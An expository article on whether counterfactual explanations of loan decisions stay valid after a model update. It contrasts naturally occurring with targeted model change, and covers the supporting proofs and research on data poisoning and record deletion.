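# Natural and Targeted Model Change in the Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations

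## Counterfactual explanations and how a model update breaks them

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision names a change to the input that would have made the model give the opposite result. The idea became popular in machine learning after *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed it as something a company could offer without disclosing how its model works. In the paper's example, an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 a year would have got it on £45,000. Such an explanation gives the applicant something to do, and researchers who study it for that purpose call it algorithmic recourse.

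But the advice is based on the lender's current model. Following it can take a year, and by then the lender may be using a different one.

One loan applicant serves as the example throughout. The outline of her case comes from *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Jiang, Leofante and colleagues; the scores are invented. She earns £50,000 and applies for a loan of £10,000 over 35 months. The lender's model gives each application a score between 0 and 1, and the lender approves those that score 0.5 or above. Her application scores 0.45, so the lender refuses her. Each further £1,000 of income would add 0.01 to her score, so the lender advises her to raise her income to £55,000. A year later she earns £55,000 and applies again, but the lender has since retrained its model on recent loans, and the new model scores applications like hers 0.02 lower. Her application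 now scores 0.48, and the lender refuses her again.

The model that produced the advice is the base model, $m$, and its replacement is the changed model, $M$. A counterfactual is valid for a model if that model gives it the desired class, here a score of at least 0.5. It survives an update if it is valid for the changed model. The £55,000 advice was valid for $m$ but did not survive the update.

Wachter and colleagues recognised this problem, noting that the advice helps if the model changes little over time or if the lender keeps an "artificially frozen" copy for each person. They also suggested that a lender could promise by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period. Either arrangement would protect the applicant at the lender's expense, since the lender would be honouring a score that its newer data contradict. Most later work allows the lender to update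 the model and looks for advice that still works afterwards.

### Why cheap advice sits at the boundary

The cost of a counterfactual is its distance from the original input, which stands in for the effort asked of the person. Most methods try to keep it low. Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, define the closest counterfactual of a refused input $x$ as

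$$C_p(x,m) = \arg\min_{x'} \|x-x'\|_p \quad \text{such that } m(x') \ge 0.5.$$

The subscript $p$ determines the distance measure. Setting $p=2$ gives ordinary straight-line distance, while $p=1$ gives the sum of the changes to each feature, which tends to produce advice to change only a few features. Raw units would make a change of one pound count as much as a change of one year, so Wachter and colleagues divide each feature's change by its typical spread in the data (the feature's median absolute deviation).

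If the score varies smoothly, the closest counterfactual must lie exactly on the decision boundary, the surface where the score equals 0.5. A point that scored 0.53 would not be the closest, because one could move it slightly towards $x$ and still keep its score above 0.5. In practice, search methods stop slightly past the boundary. When Wachter and colleagues asked what would give patients in a diabetes dataset a risk score of 0.5, the answers scored 0.51. The formula doesn't reward a margin beyond the boundary, so £55,000 is the right answer to the lender's question.

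Minimizing cost can also take the search off the data manifold, the region of input space where realistic data lie. In an early trial on law-school records, Wachter and colleagues used unscaled squared distance to find changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. The records coded race as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, the search proposed a grade-point average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. Rescaling the distance removed the worst of these values. A stricter remedy is to use the same formula but restrict $x'$ to points on the manifold, which gives the closest data-manifold counterfactual. This restriction can raise the cost but never lower it.

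In a linear model, counterfactuals farther from the original input are generally more likely to survive an update, because there is a single flat boundary and every step past it adds margin. Deep networks have boundaries that fold, so a point moving away from one stretch may be approaching another. Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) proved in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* that this can happen in a network with one hidden layer. They then tested on six datasets how well distance from the original input predicted failure after retraining. Distance explained at most 17% of the variation, and about 5% or less on most of the datasets. Stable counterfactuals did tend to be farther from the input than the closest counterfactual, so some extra distance seems necessary but not sufficient.

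### Equal accuracy, different decisions

A position on the boundary would matter little if every competent model drew the boundary in the same place. Often they don't. Model multiplicity, or predictive multiplicity, is the existence of several models that perform about equally well on a task and yet disagree about individuals. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, give a miniature case with 100 people, two yes/no features and four linear classifiers, here called A to D:

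| Features | People | True class | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 25 | − | − | − | − | + |
| (0, 1) | 25 | + | + | + | − | + |
| (1, 0) | 25 | + | + | − | + | + |
| (1, 1) | 25 | − | + | − | − | − |

Each of the four classifiers classifies 75 people correctly, and no linear classifier does better. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, and no person gets the same prediction from all four.

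If the plus sign means approval, someone at (0, 0) whom B has refused can gain B's approval only by moving to (0, 1). If the lender then replaces B with C, a person who followed that advice is refused again, because C approves only (1, 0). No input satisfies both models. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) makes the general point that advice accepted by every competing model may not exist, either because the approved regions do not overlap or because reaching the overlap requires a larger change than the person can make.

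Accuracy does limit how much two classifiers can disagree. They can differ about a person only if one of them is wrong, so the share of people on whom they differ cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. In the table, that sum is 25% plus 25%, and the classifiers do differ on 50% of people. Disagreement can also be large on real data. On the COMPAS records, which are used to predict reoffending, Marx and colleagues found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but reversed its predictions for over 17% of individuals. For 44% of individuals, the prediction depended on which such model was chosen.

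But this limit covers only people in the dataset. A counterfactual usually describes a hypothetical person, such as the same applicant with an income of £55,000, and two models can agree on every real record but disagree about her. Hamman and colleagues base their account of ordinary updates on the idea that retrained models stay close to one another on the data manifold but may diverge outside it.

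The statistician Leo Breiman named the phenomenon the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, draw the consequence that accuracy alone cannot justify the choice of a model. The set of near-best models is the Rashomon set. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, write it as

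$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{\theta : L(\theta) \le L(\hat\theta) + \epsilon\},$$

where $\theta$ stands for a model's parameters, $L$ for its loss (the training measure of error), $\hat\theta$ for the best model found, and $\epsilon$ for a small tolerance. The larger this set, the more models there are that a lender could defensibly switch to, and the more chances for a given piece of advice to fail.

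Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, were among the first to study whether a counterfactual for one model also satisfies another. They considered a lender that replaces its model after giving advice, and a lender that cannot say which of several equally good models is right. They called the extra effort that a second model imposes the "cost of negative surprise". For the loan applicant it is £2,000, since the changed model requires £57,000. They also expressed it as a ratio, the average cost of satisfying the first model divided by the average cost of satisfying both. A value of 1 means no surprise, and her case alone would give 5/7, or about 0.71.

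Their experiments compared two methods that look for the closest counterfactual with one that looks for realistic counterfactuals. The realistic method used a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns a compressed description of the data and can generate plausible new records from it. On two credit datasets, HELOC and Give Me Some Credit, they generated advice for one model and tested it on others whose error rates were within five percentage points of the first model's. The models were linear models and random forests, and the advice was tested on models of both the same type and the other type. The realistic advice carried over more often in nearly every comparison, but slightly less often from random forests to linear models on HELOC. It also required larger changes on both datasets.

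The late-payment records may explain why. Borrowers whom the model rightly approved mostly paid on time, and the realistic advice reproduced that pattern. One of the low-cost methods often left late payments as they were and found a smaller change that satisfied the model being explained. There is little reason to expect a second credit model to accept that change. Realism helps only partly, however. Jiang and colleagues point out that validity under the alternative models remained far below 100%, and Hamman and colleagues cite later work on tree-based models in which placing counterfactuals on the data manifold did not make them robust.

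### Ordinary reasons for an update

Lenders have many ordinary reasons to change a model. The most common is new data, as when last year's loans have matured and the lender adds them to the training set. The lender may also remove data, for instance when a customer asks it to erase her records, or correct wrong labels. Even on identical data, retraining a neural network with a different random seed produces a different network, because training starts from random weights. An engineer may change the hyperparameters, the settings that govern training, such as the learning rate. The lender may also adopt another architecture, with more or wider layers, or replace the neural network with a different type of model.

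Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, reproduced most of these updates on four datasets and measured how much each one changed the model's predictions. A new seed changed 4.57% of predictions on test data, but on the breast cancer data the same kind of update invalidated half of the counterfactuals from a Wachter-style search. Counterfactuals are more affected because they lie where predictions change, while most ordinary inputs lie well inside one class.

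### How fast the score can fall

Suppose the lender had advised £60,000 instead, where the base model's score is 0.55. Whether that margin is worth much depends on how steeply the score falls nearby. The Lipschitz constant $\gamma$ is an upper bound on that steepness:

$$|m(x)-m(x')| \le \gamma\,\|x-x'\| \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

With income measured in thousands of pounds and everything else fixed, $\gamma = 0.01$ means the score can drop by at most 0.01 for each £1,000. A score of 0.55 at the advised income therefore guarantees approval for every income within £5,000 of it. If $\gamma = 0.05$, the same score guarantees approval only within £1,000.

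The constant concerns changes to the input, but it is also relevant to changes to the model. If an update shifts the whole score curve by £2,000, the changed model treats £60,000 as the base model treated £58,000. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the score falls to 0.53 at worst and the advice remains valid. With $\gamma = 0.05$, it could fall to 0.45. Black and colleagues proved that, for networks in which only the last layer changes, a smaller constant around a counterfactual gives a tighter bound on how much the nearby boundary can shift. They recommend looking for counterfactuals that combine a high score with a small local constant. Their theorem does not bound the chance of failure, and a lender cannot use a Lipschitz constant to predict how far its next update will shift the curve.

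The margin that makes £60,000 safe advice therefore depends on which updates the evaluator has in mind. The evaluator may ask how likely the advice is to remain valid after the updates that normally happen, such as when the lender retrains next spring with some new loans and a new random seed. Hamman and colleagues call these updates naturally-occurring model change. The evaluator may instead ask whether anyone could produce an acceptable update that invalidates the advice. The updated model would match the old one almost everywhere and pass any check of its accuracy, but reject this applicant at £60,000. Hamman and colleagues call this targeted model change.

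## The two kinds of model change defined

### From the size of an update to its aim

Hamman and colleagues coined both terms in 2023, but the underlying problem had come up a year earlier. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles*, Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022) studied models that add up the outputs of many decision trees. They trained one on the German Credit dataset, then retrained it 20 times, leaving out a single record each time. On average, retraining invalidated about 27% of the counterfactuals from two methods that keep changes to the input small.

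Dutta and colleagues sought robustness only to small model changes, such as retraining on similar data or with slightly different hyperparameters. They excluded drastic changes, such as those that follow a major shift in the data, because they did not want advice to stay valid after every update. If a recession hits and borrowers on £60,000 start to default, the lender has good reason to refuse them, and its advice ought to change too. They also gave a short proof that no counterfactual can stay valid under every drastic change. If the new model keeps the same trees but flips every output, so that $M(x) = 1 - m(x)$, every counterfactual fails. But if $m$ was accurate, the flipped model is wrong in nearly every case, and no lender would adopt it.

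That leaves the question of what counts as small. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, had reasoned that a regularly updated model probably changes only a little each time. They therefore limited how far its parameters could move:

$$\|\text{Params}(M) - \text{Params}(m)\| < \Delta.$$

Here $\text{Params}(M)$ is the list of numbers learned in training, such as a network's weights, and $\Delta$ is a constant. Dutta and colleagues objected that a tree ensemble's parameters can change a great deal while its decisions on the data stay almost the same. Hamman and colleagues, a team that included three of the same researchers, extended the objection to neural networks. For example, swapping two hidden units in a network with one hidden layer, along with all their connections, reorders the weights but leaves every score unchanged. The reordered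 list may be far from the original.

Kostrzewa and Zięba found that briefly continuing to train an existing network on new breast cancer records moved no parameter by more than 0.008. Between networks trained from different random weights, the largest parameter difference was between 0.62 and 0.71, even though a new seed changes fewer than 5% of predictions on average. They then used the larger figure as the radius for a method that protects against random parameter changes within a chosen radius, and the method found no counterfactual for any case they tried. The check was small, but it suggests that a parameter bound loose enough to include retraining from scratch may be too loose to produce usable advice. Parameter bounds do suit updates that start from the old parameters, and researchers still use them, for example in *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* (2025).

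### Natural change, condition by condition

Hamman and colleagues put the limit on the model's outputs instead. They treat the changed model $M$ as random, since nobody knows in advance which seed or which new records the next training run will use. The base model $m$ is fixed. A model change is naturally occurring if it meets three conditions:

$$\mathbb{E}[M(x)] = m(x) \quad \text{for every input } x,$$

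$$|M(x)-M(x')| \le \gamma\,\|x-x'\| \quad \text{for all } x, x' \text{ and every possible } M,$$

$$\mathrm{Var}[M(x)] \le \nu \quad \text{for every } x \text{ on the data manifold},$$

where $\nu$ is a small constant. Two of these have forerunners in the tree paper, where Dutta and colleagues assumed that the new model's expected output at a point exceeds a score computed from the old model, and that its output varies little at points in the dataset.

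Natural model change requires the average output of the retrained models to equal the old model's output, a condition one can call centring. The base model scores the loan applicant at 0.55 if she earns £60,000. One retrained model might give her 0.52 and another 0.58, and centring allows both, provided that the average over all possible retrainings is 0.55. It doesn't allow the average to drift, so if a recession lowers the score by 0.02 in every retrained model, the average is 0.53 and the change is not natural.

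Centring also makes the advice that asks for the smallest change unreliable. At £55,000 the base model's score is exactly 0.5, so the changed models' scores also average 0.5. If they are as likely to fall below that average as above it, the advice fails about half the time. Kostrzewa and Zięba found roughly this failure rate on the breast cancer data when they changed only the seed.

Xu and Wu (2024), in *Generally-Occurring Model Change for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, call the centring condition "a bit strict and inconvenient to verify". They describe a lender that replaces a few training records and retrains from the same starting weights, taking the records in a fixed order. Because nothing in this procedure is random, only one $M$ is possible and its average output is its output, so centring requires $M$ to equal $m$ everywhere. An update can therefore be mild and not targeted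 at anyone, yet fall outside the definition. Xu and Wu propose a wider definition that limits the expected distance between $M$ and $m$ without requiring the differences to cancel out. One could also treat the choice of replaced records as random, which at least restores a distribution to average over. Either way, the evaluator has to decide what counts as random before judging whether a change is natural.

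The Lipschitz condition puts a single bound $\gamma$ on the steepness of all the changed models, though they may be steeper than the base model. This rules out narrow dips in the score. Suppose a changed model scores the applicant at 0.45 when she earns £60,000 but agrees with the base model at £61,000, where the score is 0.56. Its score would have to rise by 0.11 over £1,000, which is impossible if $\gamma$ is 0.05 per £1,000. A changed model could still give her 0.45, but only by also lowering the scores of similar applicants who earn between about £58,300 and £62,500.

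The output of a tree ensemble changes in jumps, so no finite $\gamma$ can hold for it. The 2023 definition is meant for differentiable models such as neural networks. The journal version, *Robust Algorithmic Recourse Under Model Multiplicity With Probabilistic Guarantees* (Hamman, Noorani and colleagues, 2024), adds that a shared bound is more plausible when all the models have similar architectures.

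The variance condition limits how much the changed models disagree about realistic inputs. The 2024 paper attributes this to training data, which comes mostly from the manifold, so a model becomes more confident there and can behave unpredictably elsewhere. The condition sets no limit off the manifold, so it doesn't restrict how much the changed models disagree about advice to reach a grade-point average of 8.4.

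Even on the manifold, the variance condition allows an occasional large change. Suppose one update in 100 lowers a realistic applicant's score by 0.49 and the other 99 raise it by about 0.005. The average is unchanged and the variance is just under 0.0025. A small $\nu$ makes a harmful update rare but does not rule it out.

### The link to model multiplicity

Two of the conditions together limit how far scores on real records can move. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be points on the data manifold and write $D_i = M(x_i) - m(x_i)$ for the change in the score of record $i$. Hamman and colleagues prove that

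$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|D_i|\right] \le \sqrt{\nu}.$$

The proof is one chain of inequalities:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}|D_i|\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} D_i^2}\,\right] \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\mathbb{E}[D_i^2]} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\mathrm{Var}[M(x_i)]} \le \sqrt{\nu}.$$

The proof first uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which implies that the average absolute value never exceeds the square root of the average square. By Jensen's inequality, moving the expectation inside the square root can only raise the value. The equality holds because $M(x_i)$ has mean $m(x_i)$, so the expected square of $D_i$ is the variance of $M(x_i)$. The last step applies the upper bound on the variance, and no step uses the Lipschitz condition.

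With $\nu = 0.0025$, the expected average change is at most 0.05. For comparison, Kostrzewa and Zięba found that a new seed changed predicted probabilities on test data by 0.036 on average, and random deletion of training records changed them by 0.014. If new seeds met the conditions on those datasets, $\nu$ would have to be at least $0.036^2$, or about 0.0013. These averages don't show whether real retraining meets the conditions.

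The lemma limits the expected change in scores on real records however far the parameters move, which connects natural change to the Rashomon effect. But natural change differs from the Rashomon set, which includes near-best models even if a training run is unlikely to produce them, and assigns no probabilities to its members. Hamman and colleagues say in the 2024 paper that they want to describe the models that are likely to occur "rather than the entire set".

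The average also hides differences between individuals. A change of 0.05 leaves the decision the same for most real applicants, but it can easily reverse the decision on a counterfactual that requires only small changes and lies at the boundary.

### Targeted change

Hamman and colleagues define targeted change as a model change made deliberately to invalidate a particular counterfactual $x'$. Their example is a model with $M(x) = m(x)$ almost everywhere, but $M(x') = 1 - m(x')$ at or around $x'$. For the applicant on £60,000, the score falls from 0.55 to 0.45.

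The formula is the one Dutta and colleagues used to flip a whole tree ensemble, applied here at a single point. A lender could dismiss the fully flipped model as too drastic to worry about, since it would fail any test of accuracy. The locally flipped model would pass, because a test set is unlikely to contain anyone at exactly that point. Hamman and colleagues prove that such a model always exists, so keeping the update small does not make the advice safe.

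This model also violates the conditions for natural change. It is a single, deliberately chosen model, so its average output at £60,000 is 0.45 rather than 0.55. If the change affects only one point, the score jumps there, so no Lipschitz bound can hold.

### A probability or a requirement on every model

Under natural change, the lender gives its advice and chance then selects the model, without regard to that advice. Robustness is therefore a probability. If $P$ is the distribution of possible updates and $\delta$ is the failure rate that the evaluator will accept, probabilistic robustness means

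$$\Pr_{M \sim P}\left[M(x') \ge 0.5\right] \ge 1-\delta.$$

Under targeted change, someone sees $x'$ first and then picks the model. How many of the available models would accept $x'$ is irrelevant, because that person will pick one that doesn't. Writing $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of allowed models, worst-case robustness means

$$M(x') \ge 0.5 \quad \text{for every } M \in \mathcal{A}.$$

Suppose that exactly 100 updates are possible, all equally likely, and that 97 of the resulting models approve the applicant at £60,000. Her advice survives natural change with probability 0.97. A lender that gave 1,000 people equally reliable advice would expect about 30 of them to be refused. Someone who can choose among the 100 models can defeat the advice by picking any of the other three. If all 100 models approve her at £63,000, that advice is robust in both senses, but someone able to construct a model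 outside the 100 could still defeat it.

The evaluator must also supply different inputs for the two criteria. The probability depends on $P$, so two evaluators who assume different retraining procedures can correctly report different probabilities for the same counterfactual. The worst-case criterion requires no probabilities, but it depends on which models $\mathcal{A}$ includes. Adding one very unlikely model can reverse the worst-case verdict while barely changing the probability.

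Centring and low variance are enough for a rough estimate of the probability. For a counterfactual on the manifold, Cantelli's inequality, which Dutta and colleagues applied to tree ensembles, gives

$$\Pr\left[M(x') < 0.5\right] \le \frac{\nu}{\nu + (m(x')-0.5)^2}.$$

With $\nu = 0.0025$, the chance of failure is at most 50% at £60,000, where the score is 0.55, and at most 10% at £70,000, where the score is 0.65. The true chance may be much lower. The value of $\nu$ alone cannot establish the worst-case guarantee, because the variance can be small even if a rare model rejects her.

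Evaluators can use the worst-case criterion without assuming that anyone is malicious. Upadhyay and colleagues were concerned with ordinary shifts in data, yet their algorithm repeatedly finds the permitted parameter change that most harms the current counterfactual, then adjusts the counterfactual to withstand it. Turbal and colleagues require the counterfactual to be valid for every model in an approximate Rashomon set. Jabbari minimizes the worst loss of validity across a collection of competing models, which may differ in architecture or type. All three approaches treat the model as if an opponent chose it after seeing the counterfactual, but they restrict which models the opponent may choose.

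### Sorting actual updates

An update is targeted if its choice depends on the counterfactual, and natural if it does not. The entries marked "natural" below also assume that the update meets the three conditions.

| Update | What determines it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| New random seed | Chance | Natural |
| Leaving out 1% of training records | Chance | Natural |
| Erasing records at customers' request | Customers' wishes, unrelated to the advice | Natural |
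| Erasing two selected records | Their power to invalidate advice | Targeted |
| Adding a poisoned training record | Its effect on one counterfactual | Targeted |
| Moving parameters within a bound | Chance | Natural |
| Moving parameters within the same bound | Harm to the counterfactual | Targeted |
| Retraining after a recession | New data that lower most scores | Neither |

In their experiments, Hamman and colleagues changed models by using new random seeds and by leaving out a random 1% of the training data. In 2024 they linked these omissions to the legal right to have one's data erased. They also named poisoned data, meaning training records planted to distort the model, as a possible cause of targeted change.

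Erasure shows most clearly why targeting matters. Pawelczyk (2022), in *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten*, searched for the training records whose removal would invalidate the most counterfactuals. Removing two records could invalidate up to 95% of the counterfactuals from popular methods. In the tree experiment, leaving out one record invalidated about 27% of those from the low-cost methods. The models and datasets differ, so the gap between these figures doesn't cleanly measure the effect of targeting. Still, a lender that tested only random erasures would have no reason to expect failures on the scale that Pawelczyk found. *RoCourseNet* (2022), a training method, applies the same idea to wider shifts in the data by searching for the shift that does the most damage to the counterfactuals once the model is retrained.

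Parameter changes can also be natural or targeted. Kostrzewa and Zięba moved the parameters in random directions within a bound and described the results as "typical rather than adversarial". Upadhyay and colleagues look for the worst direction. Under the same bound, a method could do well against random changes but badly against the worst one.

An update can also be large without being targeted. Dutta and colleagues trained one model on half of their training data and another on the other half, with a slightly different hyperparameter. On HELOC, only 18.7% of the counterfactuals from one method that seeks counterfactuals close to the original input remained valid under the second model, although nobody had chosen the second half to invalidate them. Definitions based on size are still common. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes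 robustness as validity under "sufficiently small changes" to the model, which would cover both retraining with a new seed and flipping the prediction at a single point.

One kind of update is hard to classify as natural or targeted. Suppose many applicants follow the lender's advice in a way that raises their scores but not their ability to repay, and then default. Next year's training data will include those defaults, and retraining will lower scores in exactly the region the advice recommended. The change is not targeted in Hamman and colleagues' sense, because nobody set out to invalidate anything. But it depends on the advice, so an evaluator who estimated survival from random seeds and random omissions would be too optimistic.

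## Why no counterfactual survives every targeted change

A model that refuses the applicant at £60,000 and otherwise behaves like the old one would invalidate the advice to earn £60,000. Hamman and colleagues proved that such a model exists for every base model and every counterfactual. The result doesn't depend on how the lender found the advice, so no search method can avoid it.

### The theorem and its proof

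Take a base model $m$ and a counterfactual $x'$ that $m$ approves, and define the changed model by

$$M(x) = \begin{cases} m(x) & \text{if } x \ne x',\\ 1-m(x') & \text{if } x = x'. \end{cases}$$

If $m(x')$ is above 0.5, then $M(x')$ is below 0.5 and the counterfactual fails. This proves the claim except for the closest counterfactual, which scores exactly 0.5. Reversing 0.5 gives 0.5 again, which still counts as approval. Setting $M(x')$ to 0.49, or any other value below 0.5, makes the counterfactual fail in this case and all the others.

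The proof doesn't depend on the cost of $x'$, its distance from the boundary or its position relative to the data manifold. A counterfactual that scores 0.99 is therefore as easy to invalidate as one that scores 0.51. Offering the applicant several alternatives doesn't help either, because the same construction can lower the score at each of them and at every other applicant's counterfactual.

The theorem does not define what makes the two models similar. In the proof, similarity means only that the models agree almost everywhere, that is, except on a set of points with no volume. If applications come from a continuous distribution, the chance that a test set of any size contains exactly $x'$ is zero.

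Jiang and colleagues summarise the usual definition of robustness as validity under "sufficiently small" changes. This definition is therefore useful only if "small" excludes the model in the proof.

### Whether smoothness rescues the counterfactual

A neural network's output varies continuously, so it can't drop at one point and stay the same everywhere around it. Hamman and colleagues allow for this by letting the models differ "at or around" the counterfactual. The Lipschitz constants determine how wide the affected region must be.

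Suppose the lender uses 20 features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, so that all possible applications fill a 20-dimensional cube. The counterfactual has a comfortable margin, $m(x') = 0.8$. The base model has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the lender accepts only changed models with a constant of at most 4. Let $\eta$ be a tiny positive number, such as 0.001, and define

$$M(x) = \min\{\,m(x),\; 0.5-\eta+4\|x-x'\|\,\}.$$

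The second expression is a cone that has its lowest point at $x'$ and rises by 4 for each unit of distance. The changed model $M$ equals the cone near $x'$ and the base model everywhere else. The minimum of two functions is never steeper than the steeper of the two, so $M$ stays within the limit of 4. Its score at $x'$ is just under 0.5, so the lender refuses the applicant.

Smoothness does force the change to spread around $x'$. At a distance $r$ from $x'$, the base model scores at least $0.8-r$, while any permitted model that refuses $x'$ scores less than $0.5+4r$. The two models must therefore differ wherever $0.5+4r \le 0.8-r$, which is everywhere within 0.06 of $x'$. But the change need not spread much farther. The base model scores at most $0.8+r$, and the cone reaches that height at $r = 0.1+\eta/3$, so $M$ and $m$ are identical beyond a radius of about 0.1.

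The same steps give a general rule. If $\gamma_m$ is the constant of the base model and $\gamma$ is a larger limit for the changed model, the models must differ within

$$\frac{m(x')-0.5}{\gamma+\gamma_m}$$

of the counterfactual and need not differ beyond about

$$\frac{m(x')-0.5}{\gamma-\gamma_m}.$$

A higher score at $x'$ widens the region that an attacker has to change, but never makes the attack impossible.

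In 20 dimensions even a ball of radius 0.1 is minute. Its volume is

$$\frac{\pi^{10}}{10!}\,(0.1)^{20} \approx 2.6\times 10^{-22}$$

of the cube. If the lender tested both models on a million applications spread evenly over the cube, the chance that even one fell inside the ball would be about 3 in $10^{16}$.

Real applications are not spread evenly, so the volume alone could be misleading. Two further facts suggest that testing on real records would not reveal the change either. First, $M$ never scores anyone higher than $m$ does, so everyone whom $m$ refused stays refused. The two models' decisions could differ only on approved records close to $x'$. Second, approved records tend to be far from the counterfactual. On the HELOC credit data, with features scaled from 0 to 1, Hamman and colleagues found that the closest counterfactual was on average 0.11 from the refused applicant, while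 the nearest approved record was 0.56 away. By the triangle inequality, the counterfactual is on average at least 0.45 from any approved record. For counterfactuals that they had moved farther from the boundary to make them more robust, the average distance is still at least 0.27. Some counterfactuals will have closer approved neighbours than these averages suggest.

A lender could try to close the gap by advising the applicant to match a real borrower whom the model approves. Then $x'$ is a record, and one decision will change in any test set that includes it. HELOC has 10,459 records, so the accuracy would change by about 0.01 percentage points.

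The cone model refuses only applications within $\eta/4$ of $x'$, so it would approve an applicant who slightly exceeded the advice. The attacker can prevent this by lowering the tip of the cone to 0.3. The changed model then refuses every application within 0.05 of $x'$, all of which $m$ would have approved with a score of at least 0.75. It still matches $m$ beyond a radius of about 0.17, and a ball of that size takes up less than $10^{-17}$ of the cube.

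A stricter limit on steepness doesn't protect the counterfactual. Suppose the lender requires the changed model to be no steeper than the base model, so both constants are 1. A cone with a slope of 1 and its tip just under 0.5 rises past 1, the highest possible score, about 0.5 from the tip. The two models can therefore be identical outside a ball of that radius, which still occupies only about $2.5\times10^{-8}$ of the cube. Inside the ball, many scores drop, but decisions change only very close to $x'$.

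Smoothness helps only if the lender also controls how the changed model scores some point near the advice. Suppose every permitted model must give a score of at least 0.75 to a record $z$ that is 0.05 from $x'$. With a limit of 4 on steepness, the score can fall by at most 0.2 between $z$ and $x'$, so every permitted model scores $x'$ at 0.55 or more. If $z$ is 0.27 away, as in the average case above, the score could fall by more than 1, so the requirement guarantees nothing about the score at $x'$. At that distance, with a steepness limit of 1, a score of 0.77 at $z$ would be just enough.

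Any guarantee against targeted change must therefore restrict the permitted models to a set in which every model assigns $x'$ the desired class. Some methods limit how far the parameters can move, and others list the competing models. Agreement on test data is too weak a restriction, even combined with a Lipschitz limit. This gives a theoretical reason for Kostrzewa and Zięba's proposed rule that experimenters specify the set of changed models, or the way of sampling them, before reporting a robustness score.

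### Attacks through the training data

The theorem shows that a suitable model exists, but not that anyone could get a lender to use it. The lender could add a special rule on top of $m$. An outsider would have to change the training data, by adding records or having some removed.

*The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) studied the first route. The attacker can query the model and compute counterfactuals for it, but knows nothing about its internals. The attacker adds plausible-looking records to the training data so that, after retraining, refused people need larger changes to be accepted. The target can be one person, a group such as women, or everyone who is refused.

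The simplest case is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each application the class of the most similar training record. Suppose income is the only feature, the nearest refused record has an income of £50,000 and the nearest approved one has an income of £60,000. The boundary lies halfway between them, so the advice that requires the smallest change from the refused person is to earn £55,000. The attacker now adds a false record of someone who earned £55,000 and defaulted. The boundary moves to £57,500, and the classifier refuses anyone who follows the old advice, because the false record is now the most similar one. Artelt and colleagues prove that one record placed this way always increases the change the targeted person must make, provided that the closest boundary point is unique.

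The general algorithm extends the idea to other models. It picks refused records near the boundary and computes three different counterfactuals for each. It then moves slightly past these counterfactuals and adds invented records labelled as refused, so that they lie where the lender's advice would send applicants.

Artelt and colleagues tested the attack on credit, diabetes and crime data, with three types of classifier and four methods of generating counterfactuals. When the attack targeted everyone at once, the cost of new counterfactuals rose in 33 of the 36 combinations. All three failures involved FACE, a method that looks for realistic counterfactuals connected to the original input by a path through the data. But the attack required a lot of false data. The tests used 10% poisoned records against two of the methods, 20% against a third and 40% against FACE. Poisoning aimed at one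 group usually widened the cost gap between groups, but often required even more false records.

Accuracy fell as the share of false records grew, most of all when the attack was aimed at everyone. A lender could notice this drop, unlike any effect of the cone model. The false records were harder to detect. Two standard outlier detection methods each found a smaller share of them than random guessing at the true rate of poisoning would have.

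These experiments measured the distance to new counterfactuals, but the applicant needs to know whether her old one still works. If an exact search now returns a counterfactual farther away than her old one, the old one is no longer valid, because the search would otherwise have returned something at least as close. Most methods in the experiments do not return the exact closest counterfactual, so for them a greater distance is weaker evidence that the old advice has failed. The reported medians also don't show how many individual pieces of advice failed.

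Poisoning for a single person is targeted change in the strict sense when the attacker uses her counterfactual to place the false records, as in the nearest-neighbour case. Poisoning for a group or for everyone is also deliberate, but the attacker aims to make recourse harder across a population and may invalidate a particular person's advice without singling it out.

Removing records can do more damage with far fewer of them, as Pawelczyk's search for the most harmful deletions showed. For linear regression, the analysis starts from a formula for the effect of deleting record $i$ on the model's weights:

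$$d_i = (X^\top X)^{-1}x_i\,\frac{r_i}{1-h_{ii}}.$$

Here $X$ is the table of training inputs and $x_i$ is the deleted record. The residual $r_i$ is the model's error on that record, and the leverage $h_{ii}$ measures how unusual the record is. Deleting an unusual record that the model fits badly therefore moves the weights most. The score at a counterfactual $x'$ can change by at most $\|x'\|$ times the length of the longest $d_i$.

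Finding the worst set of several records to delete is NP-hard in general, so the paper uses approximations. A greedy search tries deleting each record in turn, keeps the most harmful deletion, refits the model and repeats. A second search gives every record an adjustable weight and uses gradient descent to find the few weights that matter most. The main experiments used the HELOC dataset and records of law-school students. Anyone with a predicted score below the median counted as needing advice, and a counterfactual failed if its score dropped back below the median after the deletions.

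The paper gives different numbers for how many deletions it takes to invalidate 95% of counterfactuals. The abstract says two records and the list of contributions says one, while the results section gives five for linear models and roughly nine for models that approximate very wide neural networks. Even nine is a tiny number in a dataset of thousands, and random deletions did much less harm.

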